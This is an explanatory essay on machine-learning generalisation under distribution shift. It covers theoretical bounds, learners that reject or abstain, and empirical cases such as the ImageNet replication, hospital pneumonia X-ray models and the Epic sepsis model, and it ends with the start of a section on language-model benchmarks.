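Ben-David and colleagues show that reweighting can help a lot or do great harm, and that the learner can't tell which. For example, dry-season papayas might be spread evenly along a softness scale from 0 to 1, and be tasty below 0.7, bad from 0.7 to 0.9, and tasty again above 0.9. The learner must choose a single cutoff and call everything below it tasty. The best choice is 0.7, with an error of 10%. After the rains, every papaya has a softness above 0.9. If these are still tasty, the cutoff of 0.7 is wrong about all of them, while a learner that reweights towards the softest papayas is right about all of them. If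 very soft papayas now taste bad, the results are reversed. The training labels and the unlabelled papayas are the same in both cases.

Reweighting also needs training data that cover the deployment distribution. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) notes that this condition typically fails in high-dimensional problems, and that reweighted estimates can vary greatly from sample to sample.

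A popular alternative for neural networks is to learn features whose distribution is similar in training and deployment, and to predict from those features. *On Learning Invariant Representations for Domain Adaptation* constructs a counterexample in which such features give a small training error but fail in deployment. For a similar example, suppose that in the dry season half the papayas are orange and tasty and half are green and bad, while after the rains half are red and bad and half are yellow and tasty. A learner that records only whether a papaya is reddish (orange or red) finds that half are reddish in both seasons. The rule it learns in the dry season, "reddish papayas are tasty", makes no errors in that season but misclassifies every papaya after the rains.

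With the original colours, the rule "orange and yellow papayas are tasty" was right in both seasons, so λ was zero. Keeping only reddishness removes the divergence, but every rule's errors in the two seasons then add up to 1. λ therefore rises to 1, and the learner can't observe the increase. *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Stavropoulos, 2026) makes the same criticism of reweighting methods that minimise the measurable terms, since they can increase λ by any amount.

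### More data from the wrong distribution

Shai Ben-David, Shai Shalev-Shwartz and Ruth Urner asked in *Domain adaptation* (2012) whether a larger sample from a different distribution can replace a sample from the deployment distribution. It can if the two distributions overlap enough, and the weight ratio measures this overlap. For a training distribution P, a deployment distribution Q and a given ε, the weight ratio ρ is the smallest value of P(E)/Q(E) over all sets of inputs E with Q(E) ≥ ε. If ρ is 0.1, any set of inputs with probability at least ε in deployment is at most ten times rarer in training.

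Aaronson, Lee and Li (2026), in *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, use this ratio to extend the ordinary PAC guarantee. They assume that one rule in H is perfect under both distributions. A rule that is wrong on at least a fraction ε of deployment cases must then be wrong on at least a fraction ερ of training cases. The rest of the PAC proof is the same, with ερ in place of ε. For the million rules about 20 kinds of papaya, the newcomer needed 370 examples for an error of at most 5% with 99% confidence. With ρ = 0.1, the same guarantee requires 18.47/0.005, or 3,694, examples.

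The weight ratio can give a useful guarantee when total variation distance does not. If the share of orange papayas falls from 80% to 20%, and the mix within each colour stays the same, the total variation distance is 0.60. That guarantees only that a model with no errors in the first season will be wrong about at most 60% of papayas in the second. But green papayas were a quarter as common in training as in the second season, so the weight ratio ρ is 0.25, and 1,478 examples are enough to restore the full guarantee. The results differ because the distance bound holds for any fixed model, while the extra examples are likely to eliminate rules that are wrong about green papayas.

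The newcomer can check the ratio for colours by counting, but cannot check it for every possible event, because no feasible sample reveals every difference between two distributions. When the relevant groups are known in advance, a developer can improve the ratio by collecting more examples of the rare groups. The total sample a learner needs can also be very large, but Ben-David and Urner found that in some settings most of it can be unlabelled deployment data, and the labelled sample can be as small as in ordinary PAC learning.

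If the market sells no green papayas during training, ρ is zero and the theorem gives no guarantee, however many examples the learner sees. Aaronson and colleagues say that ρ is zero in most cases of practical interest, because deployment includes inputs that never occurred in training.

### When a different training distribution works better

Overlap between the training and test distributions is not always necessary, and a mismatch sometimes helps. Pérez-Guijarro proved the second point by constructing a learning problem around a secret key.

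Each possible rule has an n-bit key. Anyone who knows the key can compute the rule quickly, but the labels look random to an efficient learner without it, so training on inputs drawn uniformly from all 2^n possibilities doesn't help. Pérez-Guijarro then changes each rule on n particular inputs so that each of their labels gives one bit of the key. A learner trained only on those n inputs soon has the whole key and can label every other input. If the training examples come from the uniform test distribution instead, they almost never include these inputs. For n = 40, the chance that a given example is one of them is about four in 100 billion.

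The helpful training distribution gives zero probability to nearly every test input, so the weight ratio is zero, but the learner still succeeds. The result depends on the learner having limited computing time, because with unlimited time it could find the rule from a moderate number of ordinary examples. It also depends on some examples being far more informative than others, and Pérez-Guijarro leaves open whether more natural problems have this property.

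### Learners that can reject a deployment

The methods so far always return a rule, even when the evidence for it is poor. Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2024), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, let the learner reject the deployment data instead. The learner receives labelled training examples and unlabelled deployment inputs, runs a test, and either rejects or accepts and returns a rule. It must satisfy two conditions, each with probability at least 1 − δ:

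- **Soundness:** if the learner accepts, its rule has an error of at most ε under Q.
- **Completeness:** if the inputs have the same distribution in training and deployment, the learner accepts.

Without completeness, a learner could satisfy the definition by always rejecting. Soundness must hold whatever the deployment inputs are. The simplest version still assumes that one rule from a known class labels both the training and the deployment data correctly. The efficient algorithms also assume a convenient training distribution, such as a Gaussian or a uniform distribution over lists of yes-or-no answers.

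Their most widely applicable method is moment matching. A moment here is the average of a product of features, such as how often two yes-or-no answers agree. The learner proceeds as follows:

1. It estimates every moment of up to k features from the deployment inputs.
2. If any of them is far from its value in training, the learner rejects.
3. Otherwise, it fits the best polynomial of degree k to the labelled training data and uses the polynomial's sign as its prediction.

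For lists of 40 yes-or-no answers and k = 3, this means checking 10,700 averages, although there are about 1.1 trillion possible lists. The check is enough when one low-degree polynomial is never above the true rule, another is never below it, and the average squared gap between them is small in training. This squared gap is itself a polynomial, so its average depends only on moments. If the moments match, an approximation that was close in training is also close in deployment.

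A more intuitive test exists for halfspaces, which compare a weighted sum of the features with a cutoff. When the cutoff is zero, the learner can locate the boundary between the two labels very precisely from the training data. It then counts the deployment inputs that are too close to the boundary to label with confidence, and accepts if there are few.

The running time of these methods depends heavily on the class of rules. For decision trees of a fixed size and a fixed ε, it grows polynomially with the number of features d. The time is much longer for convex sets and for monotone rules, in which changing a feature from no to yes never turns a positive label negative. For these classes, any learner that must certify its performance under a shift needs time exponential in d, while ordinary PAC learners need time exponential in roughly the square root of d.

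### What acceptance certifies

If no rule in the class fits both distributions perfectly, λ appears in the guarantee again. Klivans and colleagues prove that no learner of this kind can guarantee an error below a constant multiple of λ, plus ε. The reversed papaya example shows why. The stalls look the same in both seasons, so completeness requires the learner to accept, and its rule is then wrong 84% of the time. This is consistent with the guarantee because λ is 1, but a user who sees only "accept" can't tell that λ is so large.

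*Efficient Discrepancy Testing for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues, 2024) brings the guaranteed error close to the theoretical optimum. The paper proves that the usual divergence is hard to compute in general, and avoids the problem by comparing the learned rule only with plausible alternatives. It also separates training from testing, so a hospital with little computing power could check a model that someone else had trained.

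A learner can satisfy the definition of completeness and still reject every harmless shift, because it does not have to accept unless the input distributions are identical. To address this, Chandrasekaran and colleagues also give, for some classes, learners that accept a wide range of deployment distributions, including some far from the training distribution, provided the inputs are neither too spread out nor too concentrated in one place.

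Stavropoulos improved the error guarantee again in 2026. Standard guarantees allow an error of up to three times the lowest in the class, plus ε, even when the training and deployment distributions are identical. For the unchanged papaya market, that is the 48% from the earlier bound. Stavropoulos trains a predictor to satisfy a condition called shift multiaccuracy. For every rule f in the class, the predictor must disagree with f on deployment inputs at most slightly more often than f is wrong in training.

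This applies to the best single rule for both distributions, so the predictor disagrees with that rule in deployment at most as often as the rule errs in training. The rule's training and deployment errors add up to λ, so the predictor's deployment error is at most λ plus the small margin. For the unchanged market, the bound falls from 48% to about 32%. The learner can check the condition without deployment labels, but λ remains unknown.

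### Abstaining on individual cases

When only some deployment cases are unfamiliar, a learner can refuse those and answer the rest. In PQ learning, which Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues introduced in 2020, the learner returns a rule and a selector that decides which cases to answer. The selector may refuse at most a fraction ε of training cases, and the probability that the learner answers a deployment case wrongly must also be at most ε. A newcomer who has tasted only orange papayas could judge orange ones and decline to judge green ones. The definition sets no fixed limit on refusals in deployment, so a newcomer who declined to judge any papaya in an all-green market would still satisfy it.

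Case-by-case abstention looks like the harder task. Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift*, proved that the two are computationally equivalent when the learner must cope with every training distribution. Their proof turns a learner that accepts or rejects whole deployments into one that abstains on single cases:

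1. Run the accept-or-reject learner. If it accepts, use its rule for every case.
2. If it rejects, it has detected a difference between the training and deployment inputs. A learner that used m samples to do this yields a test on a single input that does better than chance by an amount of order 1/m.
3. Use such weak tests to divide the inputs into regions, and run the learner again within the regions. Continue until each region is either one where the learner accepts, or one that contains almost exclusively training inputs or almost exclusively deployment inputs.
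4. Answer in the regions where the learner accepts, and abstain in those that contain almost exclusively deployment inputs. The regions of training inputs hardly matter, because few deployment cases fall there.

Researchers already had strong evidence that case-by-case abstention is computationally hard without assumptions about the training distribution, even for halfspaces. The equivalence implies that accepting or rejecting whole deployments must be equally hard. It would be at least as hard as PAC learning DNF formulas, which are lists of alternative conditions such as "orange and soft, or green and small". Learning them efficiently is a long-standing open problem. Klivans and colleagues avoided this difficulty for halfspaces by letting the learner request labels for inputs of its choice before it sees the deployment data.

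The prospects are better when the training distribution is convenient. *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues, 2026) gave the first quasipolynomial-time algorithm (only slightly slower than polynomial) for case-by-case abstention with DNF formulas, assuming that all training inputs are equally likely. The algorithm first learns a rule from the training data. It then repeatedly searches for a group of inputs that is much more common in deployment than in training, and abstains on that group. Each group is described by the rule's prediction and a polynomial.

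Their guarantee is weaker when the selector must answer more cases. Suppose the best joint rule has an error of 1% in both training and deployment, and no rule has a lower training error. If the selector may refuse 10% of training cases, the bound on wrong answers in deployment is 21% plus ε. If it may refuse 20%, the bound falls to 11% plus ε. Some such trade-off is unavoidable. According to Chandrasekaran and colleagues, Goldwasser's group found simple examples in which either the error or the refusal rate must be on the order of the square root of the joint rule's training error, which is 10% when that error is 1%.

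### The red pixel

Aaronson and colleagues begin with a shift that seems harmless. A neural network is trained to tell cats from dogs using photographs whose top-left pixel is always red, and is then tested on a photograph in which that pixel is yellow. The network should still classify the animal correctly. But its training data fit two rules equally well, one that always labels the animal correctly and one that does so when the pixel is red but swaps the labels when it is yellow. The total variation distance is 1, the weight ratio is zero, and the divergence is as large as it can be if H contains both rules. The earlier bounds therefore give no reason to expect the network to succeed.

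Their explanation is sparsity, a preference for rules that depend on few features. Suppose that the true rule f uses at most k features of the input, and that the learner returns a rule h that also uses at most k features and fits the training data. The theorem guarantees that, given enough examples, h will probably have an error of at most ε under every deployment distribution that agrees with the training distribution on the features used by f or h, however the other features change.

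The proof uses the fact that whether h and f agree on a case depends only on the features that at least one of them uses. If those features have the same joint distribution in deployment as in training, h and f disagree equally often in both, and the ordinary PAC guarantee bounds that rate. Another version of the theorem replaces the requirement that the two distributions match exactly on these features with a lower bound on the features' weight ratio.

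The training and test distributions have to agree on the features that h uses as well as those that f uses. A rule that used the pixel would fit the training data perfectly and fail in deployment, even though f does not depend on the pixel.

The learner doesn't have to know in advance which features matter, and searching for them requires few extra examples. With 1,000 yes-or-no features and rules that use three of them, the finite-class formula gives 582 examples for an error of at most 5% with 99% confidence. With a million features, it gives 997.

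Checking the theorem's condition is harder, because the developer can see which three features h uses but not which three f uses. The developer would therefore have to compare the training and deployment distributions on every set of six features that includes the three in h. With 1,000 features there are about 165 million such sets, which a computer could manage. But some of those sets would include the top-left pixel, so the check would fail if that pixel turned yellow in deployment. To benefit from the theorem's tolerance of harmless changes, the developer has to know something about which features can change without harm.

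Using 2024 US census data, Aaronson and colleagues trained models on Californians to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, then tested them on Texans. A penalty controlled how many of the 711 columns of data each model used. Accuracy in Texas, averaged over the two income groups, peaked at 86.8% with about 102 columns and fell to 77.3% with about 702. These models scored 87.5% and 87.6% on held-out Californians, so testing on the training distribution did not reveal the difference.

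This fits the theory, but the number of columns can't be the whole explanation. Accuracy in Texas was still 85.4% with about 604 columns, but it was 79.0% with an average of 700.6 and 77.3% with 701.8, so the last drop came with almost no change in sparsity. The penalty also shrinks the weights on the remaining columns, which may account for part of the effect. Aaronson and colleagues call the result an association because they don't know which features truly determine income.

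### Green, grue and the choice of features

The red pixel is a modern form of Nelson Goodman's 1946 "grue" puzzle. In Aaronson and colleagues' version, "grue" things switch from green to blue on 1 January 2030, and "bleen" things do the reverse.

Goodman's argument implies that whether sparsity favors green over grue depends on which words are taken as basic. If "green" is basic, predicting that emeralds are green requires one feature, whether the stone is an emerald, while predicting that they are grue also requires the date. But people who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" as their basic words would define green as "grue until 2030 and bleen thereafter", and would think that green included an unnecessary date.

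The same reversal works for the photographs. Suppose we replace the feature "cat or dog" with a new feature, z, which is 1 for a cat with a red pixel or a dog with a yellow one, and 0 otherwise. A learner that receives z and the colour of the pixel has the same information as before, but the rule that fails on yellow pixels now uses one feature and the correct rule uses two. The theorem is still true, but preferring the sparsest rule leads to the wrong choice.

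As a reply to Goodman, then, the theorem is circular, because it takes the choice of features as given. Aaronson and colleagues are open about this, since they first assume that the world reaches us through "distinguished features", such as visual and auditory channels. They add a precise statement of how much follows once someone has chosen the features.

They also offer a version that depends less on this choice. It counts how many weighted sums of the features a rule needs, so rotating the coordinates makes no difference. But it still doesn't exclude grue-like rules. If "cat" is coded as 1 and "dog" as 0, and a yellow pixel as 1 and a red one as 0, the faulty rule answers "cat" exactly when the two features sum to 1. It therefore needs only one weighted sum, just like the correct rule. Excluding it requires a restriction on how rules may use the sum, such as allowing only a single cutoff,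 and that restriction is again a choice about which rules are simple.

*"Occam"-style Bounds for Long Programs* raises a more general objection to using learning theorems to justify Occam's razor, the preference for simple explanations: the razor is "about truth, not about generalization performance". Under distribution shift, a developer who cares only about performance has more reason to care about truth as well, because a false rule that performs well on cases resembling the training data may fail on other cases, where a true rule would still work.

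The best defence of particular features is that they come from instruments. A camera records a pixel's colour in the same way whatever the date, so colour is a more natural starting point for an image classifier than grue. But a camera doesn't record whether the animal is a cat, so a network has to work that out from thousands of pixels. A rule that uses 10,001 pixels is hardly less sparse than one that uses 10,000, so for raw photographs, counting features gives very little reason to expect the network to ignore the yellow pixel.

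## What happened when image and medical models met new data

The bounds for shifted data depend on quantities that developers usually can't measure, so researchers have also collected new data and counted the mistakes that existing models make on it. Most of the well-known experiments date from before 2025 and used models that are now obsolete, but they still matter because the researchers knew a good deal about how the new data differed from the old.

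### Rebuilding ImageNet

ImageNet, a collection of photographs in a thousand classes such as "goldfish" and "throne", was the leading test for image classifiers for most of the 2010s. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues made a new test set of 10,000 photographs by repeating the original procedure as closely as they could.

The team searched the photo-sharing site Flickr for pictures uploaded in about the same period as the original ImageNet pictures. They then showed paid online workers grids of 48 pictures, which included ImageNet originals, and asked them to select those that belonged to a given class. At least ten workers judged each picture. The share who selected a picture is its selection frequency, a rough measure of how easy the picture is to recognise. For each class, the team then chose ten new pictures whose selection frequencies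 were spread like those of the originals.

Accuracy fell by roughly 11 to 14 percentage points. The best model dropped from 82.9% to 72.2%. Chance can't explain this, because the margin of error on the new test set was about one point. Reuse of the old test set is also an unlikely cause. Across all the models, accuracy on the new pictures was close to

1.11 × (accuracy on the old pictures) − 20.2%,

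so each point gained on the old test set went with slightly more than a point on the new one, the opposite of what overfitting from reuse would usually cause. Recht and colleagues note that this doesn't rule out overfitting that costs every model about the same amount.

The ranking of the models changed little. The best model on the old pictures came third on the new ones, and the fourth-best came first, though both scored 72.2%. Of the eight ImageNet models in the paper's summary, which range from first place to 65th, none moved by more than three places. Recht and colleagues also rebuilt CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small images in ten classes. The best model on the original CIFAR-10 was also the best on the new version, but its accuracy fell from 98.4% to 95.5%.

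The researchers attributed the drop to the new pictures being slightly harder. To test this, they built two more versions from the same Flickr candidates, using pictures that more workers had selected. Compared with the original test set, average accuracy was 2.1 points higher on the version with the most-selected pictures, 3.2 points lower on an intermediate version, and 11.8 points lower on the version meant to match ImageNet. The researchers had checked the labels in all three. The choice of selection rule therefore changed accuracy by about 14 points, more than the range across nearly all models newer than AlexNet, a network from 2012.

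### How much of the drop came from noise

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues argued in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (2020) that a statistical error in the matching made the rebuilt test set harder. They illustrated the error with two piles of coins, one rigged to always land heads and one fair. Someone flips each fair coin ten times and keeps those that land heads every time. About one in a thousand passes, and its record looks the same as a rigged coin's, but it will land heads only half the time on further flips.

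A picture's selection frequency is noisy when only ten workers judge it. Flickr search results include many pictures that fit their class badly, so a new picture selected by seven of ten workers probably has a true frequency below 70%. ImageNet's creators had already removed most bad pictures, so an original picture with the same score is more likely to have a true frequency above 70%. Matching old and new pictures by score therefore pairs easier old pictures with harder new ones.

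Engstrom and colleagues measured the frequencies again with 40 workers per picture. The original pictures averaged 85.2% and the new ones 80.7%, whereas Recht's team had measured 71% and 73%. After correcting for the difference, they estimated that 3.6 points (plus or minus 1.5) of an 11.7-point drop in accuracy remained unexplained. Simpler corrections left 5.7 and 4.6 points unexplained. They also repeated the original matching with five workers per picture instead of ten, and the drop grew from 12 points to 14, as their account predicts.

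This is strong evidence about the cause, and it fits the view of Recht's team that the new pictures were harder. It also shows how hard it is to sample twice from the same distribution. The team followed a documented procedure, used the same website and checked that the two sets matched, but still got a noticeably different distribution. A model's error can't change by more than the total variation distance between the two distributions, so if overfitting played no part, that distance was about 0.1 or more.

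Rebuilding a test set by the original procedure also can't show whether models have adapted to that procedure. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues, 2020) kept the original test pictures but relabelled them with a more careful method. Recent models' gains were substantially smaller under the new labels, so some of the apparent progress had come from learning the quirks of ImageNet's labelling, which the rebuilt test set would have shared.

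### Guessing which dataset a picture came from

If two datasets were samples from one distribution, no classifier could do better than guessing when identifying which of them a picture outside its training data came from. Torralba and Efros (2011) applied this test to 12 popular datasets in *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*. They trained a simple classifier on 1,000 pictures from each dataset, and it correctly identified the source of new pictures 39% of the time, compared with 8% for guessing.

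The datasets were built for different purposes, and some contained more city scenes or more professional photographs than others. Even when Torralba and Efros cut out only the cars, a classifier identified which of five datasets a car came from 61% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. One dataset tended to show cars from the side, for example, and ImageNet had many racing cars.

These differences affected ordinary tasks too. Torralba and Efros trained classifiers to find pictures containing cars and scored them by average precision, which is high when the pictures with cars come at the top of the classifier's list. The classifiers averaged 53.4% on the dataset they were trained on and 27.5% on five others. But a classifier trained on ImageNet to find people did better on the other datasets, averaging 33.9% compared with 20.7% on ImageNet, because some of them were easier.

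Researchers spent the next decade building larger and more varied datasets. In *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, Liu and He (2024) repeated the game of guessing which dataset a picture came from, using a million training pictures from each of three of these datasets, YFCC, CC and DataComp. A neural network identified the source of held-out pictures 84.7% of the time, compared with 33.3% for random guessing. Twenty volunteers with a machine-learning background, who could browse the training pictures for as long as they liked, averaged 45.4%.

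Liu and He ruled out two simple explanations for the network's ability to tell the datasets apart. The network might have relied on traces of image compression, but its accuracy was still 68.4% after they shrank every picture to 32 by 32 pixels. It might also have memorised pictures, so they divided YFCC at random into three groups and trained a network to tell those apart. That network could memorise small training groups perfectly, but it did no better than guessing on held-out pictures. This is the expected result when groups share a distribution, whereas the network trained on the real datasets did better than guessing.

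The 84.7% accuracy also puts a lower limit on how much the datasets differ. The network's success rates on the three add up to about 254%. None can exceed 100%, so its rates on any two, such as YFCC and CC, add up to at least 154%. If those two rates are a and b, the network answers "YFCC" for a share a of YFCC's pictures and at most 1 − b of CC's. The probability of that answer therefore differs between the two datasets by at least a + b − 1. Apart from sampling error, this means the total variation distance between any two of the three datasets is at least 0.54.

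A distance this large shows that the distributions differ, but it doesn't determine how many more mistakes a model will make. The volunteers noticed that DataComp had many products on white backgrounds, which might hardly matter to a model that recognises animals. Liu and He tested how such differences affect models, using networks that learn general visual features. On every dataset, the network trained on that dataset had the lowest loss. Training on an equal mixture of six datasets gave the lowest average loss.

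### Pneumonia at three hospitals

Medical images also contain traces of the hospital they came from. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained networks to find pneumonia in chest X-rays. They had 158,323 images from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. They split the NIH and Mount Sinai images by patient, so that no patient appeared in both the training and the test data.

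AUC is the probability that a model gives a higher score to a random patient with pneumonia than to a random patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. A network trained on NIH images had an AUC of 0.750 on new NIH patients and 0.695 at Mount Sinai. One trained at Mount Sinai had an AUC of 0.802 there and 0.717 at NIH. Both also had lower AUCs on images from Indiana, but only 39 of those images showed pneumonia, so those drops could have been due to chance.

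A network trained on both NIH and Mount Sinai images seemed much better, with an AUC of 0.931 on held-out patients from the two hospitals combined. Its AUC on images from Indiana was only 0.815. It also did far worse on each training hospital separately, with AUCs of 0.805 for Mount Sinai and 0.733 for NIH, about the same as those of the networks trained on one hospital.

The combined score was high because 34.2% of Mount Sinai's images showed pneumonia, compared with 1.2% of NIH's. In the combined test set, about nine in ten pneumonia cases came from Mount Sinai and about eight in ten of the other images came from NIH. A rule that ignored the X-ray and gave every Mount Sinai patient a higher score than every NIH patient would have an AUC of 0.861. Networks can easily learn such a rule, since a network trained to identify the hospital was right for more than 99.9% of images from these two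 hospitals. One clue was a metal token that technicians place on the patient to mark left and right, but most parts of the image were each enough to identify the hospital.

The held-out test correctly estimated how well the network would rank a mixture of patients from these two hospitals in those proportions. But no doctor works with that mixture. A doctor at Mount Sinai needs to tell Mount Sinai patients apart, and the relevant figure for that task was 0.805.

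The hospitals' labels also differed. At Mount Sinai, an image was labeled positive if the radiologist mentioned pneumonia as a possibility, which may be one reason its pneumonia rate was so high. Some of the drop in performance between hospitals may therefore come from different definitions of "pneumonia".

### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018, Epic Systems, which makes hospital records software, released a model that warns staff about patients likely to develop sepsis. According to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Epic developed and validated the model on 405,000 patient encounters. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it.

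In 2021, Andrew Wong and colleagues published a test of Epic's sepsis model on patients at the University of Michigan's hospital from December 2018 to October 2019. The model's AUC was 0.63, below the range of 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported. The review *Physiological Data Integration and Predictive Modeling in Intensive Care* reports that the model caught 33% of sepsis cases, and that only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. It raised alerts for nearly a fifth of all hospitalised patients (MedCity News, 2021).

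The two studies identified sepsis differently, so the whole gap should not be attributed to a difference in patients. In University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, a member of the team says Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which the team considered imprecise and not clinically meaningful. The same patient could therefore count as a sepsis case in one study and not in the other.

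Later tests of the original model confirmed that Michigan was not a special case. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combined studies covering 922,754 cases and found an average AUC of 0.65. Chance explained almost none of the variation between sites. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that published AUCs ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83, so a hospital could not have relied on any single figure to predict how well the model would work there.

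In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis model, which each hospital can adjust to its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 encounters at four US health systems, all of which had adjusted it. They set the alert threshold at each site so the model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

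| Health system | Patients with sepsis | AUC | Flagged patients who had sepsis | Alert threshold (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 13% | 14 |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 0.85 | 26% | 29 |
| Emory Healthcare | 3.5% | 0.90 | 25% | 37 |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 0.92 | 20% | 35 |

The new version of Epic's sepsis model beat the old one at every site, on every measure. Its AUC was close to the 0.83 to 0.86 that Epic had reported. But a hospital can't work out its number of false alarms from the AUC. MetroHealth had the highest AUC, yet a smaller share of its alerts were correct than in Oregon, because sepsis was less than a third as common at MetroHealth. The same threshold also doesn't work the same way at every hospital. Michigan had to raise an alert at a score of 14 to catch the same share of cases that Emory caught at 37.

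These results may somewhat overstate the model's performance. The study identified sepsis partly from orders for antibiotics and laboratory cultures, and an alert can prompt a doctor to place those orders. Sepsis rates didn't change noticeably after the hospitals switched versions, which suggests any such effect was small. The study also left out patients who developed sepsis in their first hour without a blood count, because the model can't score them reliably. At Michigan they made up 30% of all sepsis cases.

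### Accuracy on a line

Recht's team found that when ImageNet models' accuracies on the old and new test sets are plotted against each other, the points lie close to a straight line. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) looked for the same pattern elsewhere, using more than 3,000 models. It took some of its tests from *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), a benchmark of shifts that occur in real applications. In one test, models trained on satellite images from 2002 to 2013 had to classify images from 2016 to 2018. In another, models had to name the animals in photographs from automatic cameras that had supplied none of the training images.

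The points often fell almost exactly on a line after a rescaling that stretches differences near 0% and 100%. R², a measure of fit that equals 1 when every point is on the line, was 0.996 for 219 models on the rebuilt ImageNet and 0.984 for 162 models on the satellite images. Training a model for longer, or on more data, usually moved it along the line rather than off it. Even old methods such as nearest neighbours, which labels a case by copying the labels of the most similar training examples, followed the same line as neural networks on CIFAR-10.

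The bound based on total variation distance gives no reason to expect this, since it allows two models with equal test accuracy to have very different accuracies on new data, as long as neither model's accuracy changes by more than that distance. Recht and colleagues offer a simple model that would produce a line. Each picture has a difficulty t and each classifier has a skill s, and the classifier labels the picture correctly with probability Φ(s − t), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. If difficulties are normally distributed with mean μ and standard deviation 1, the classifier's accuracy is Φ((s − μ)/√2).

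In this model, two classifiers with skills of 1.5 and 1 have accuracies of 86% and 76% when the average difficulty is 0, and 76% and 64% when it is 0.5. The better classifier stays ahead and loses less accuracy, as happened on the rebuilt ImageNet. Recht and colleagues present the model as an illustration rather than the true explanation. It produces this pattern because its classifiers differ only in skill and the same pictures are hard for all of them.

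### Where the line breaks down

Real models can also differ in the clues they use. One WILDS task is to find tumours in tissue images from a hospital that supplied no training data and whose staining and imaging differ. Miller and colleagues found that among models with 95% accuracy on images from familiar hospitals, accuracy on images from the new one ranged from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95%. For the wildlife cameras, R² was 0.881 among models first trained on ImageNet and 0.536 among the others.

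Models with higher test accuracy can even do worse on shifted data than models with lower test accuracy. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that noisy data combined with irrelevant features can be enough to cause this. Features that predict the label only in the training data can have the same effect.

Zech's team had produced such a reversal with X-rays. They assembled five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each of two hospitals. Pneumonia affected 5% of the patients in every set, but the split of cases between the hospitals varied. They trained a network on each set, then tested it on held-out patients with the same split and on patients in Indiana.

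| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC, same split | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |

The five networks' ranking in Indiana is exactly the reverse of their ranking on the familiar hospitals, so a developer who chose the top scorer on the familiar hospitals would have picked the worst network for Indiana. The more a network could gain by recognising the hospital, the better it did on the familiar hospitals and the worse it did in Indiana. Indiana had so few pneumonia cases that the small differences between neighbouring rows could be chance, and each network had a slightly different test on the familiar hospitals. But the network that scored highest on the familiar hospitals lost about 0.26 in Indiana, while the balanced one lost almost nothing.

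### Choosing a model and forecasting its errors

The evidence that models keep their rankings on new data is therefore good for rebuilt benchmarks and some natural shifts, but poor where models can use clues specific to a site. A better design may also keep its advantage when researchers retrain it on different data, rather than only testing the finished model there. Recht and colleagues cite a study by Kornblith and colleagues, who retrained ImageNet models on other image-classification datasets and found that the better ImageNet models usually did better there too.

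Results on data from practical applications are less encouraging. *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?* (2023) tested network designs on six datasets unlike the photographs common on the internet. On four of them, designs newer than VGG, a network from 2014, brought little or no improvement. On several datasets, extra training data or artificially varied copies of the training images helped more than a newer design. A benchmark ranking is thus reasonable evidence for choosing between two models when the new task resembles the benchmark and neither model has an obvious shortcut. It is weaker evidence that the difference between them will be large enough to matter.

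A developer can't tell from a stable ranking how often the chosen model will err on new data. A model with 80% accuracy on the original ImageNet pictures would typically score about 82%, 77% or 68% on the three rebuilt versions, depending on the version. When models' accuracies on a rebuilt version were plotted against their original accuracies, the points lay close to a line, but each version had a different line, and nobody could have calculated its position from the original scores. A developer can find the line by testing several models on labelled cases from the new source, but could also use those cases to test the chosen model directly.

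The sepsis results support replacing the first version of Epic's model with the second, but they don't show how many false alarms a particular hospital's nurses will have to deal with. Wong and colleagues advise each institution to measure the model's performance locally, which requires many patients when the disease is rare. At MetroHealth's overall sepsis rate of 2.2%, a sample of 1,000 patients would include about 22 cases. If the model caught 60% of them, the margin of error on that figure would be about 20 percentage points.

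## Language-model benchmarks and real use

The image and medical models each performed one task, so "new data" meant more photographs or more patients. Developers train a general-purpose language model to predict the next word in a vast collection of text, then to follow instructions and carry out many kinds of tasks. One person may ask it about a tax form, while another has it work for hours on a company's software. Because its training and uses are so varied, researchers have to define its training, test and deployment distributions before they can compare them.

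### Three distributions that are hard to name

Language models are trained to predict the next word in a stretch of text, whereas benchmarks grade their whole answers to questions or tasks. A random split ensures that P_train = P_test for an image classifier, but the equality has no obvious meaning when training and test examples differ in this way. Holding out a random part of the training text would only measure how well the model predicts more text of the same kind. Outsiders often can't do this because developers don't disclose the text.

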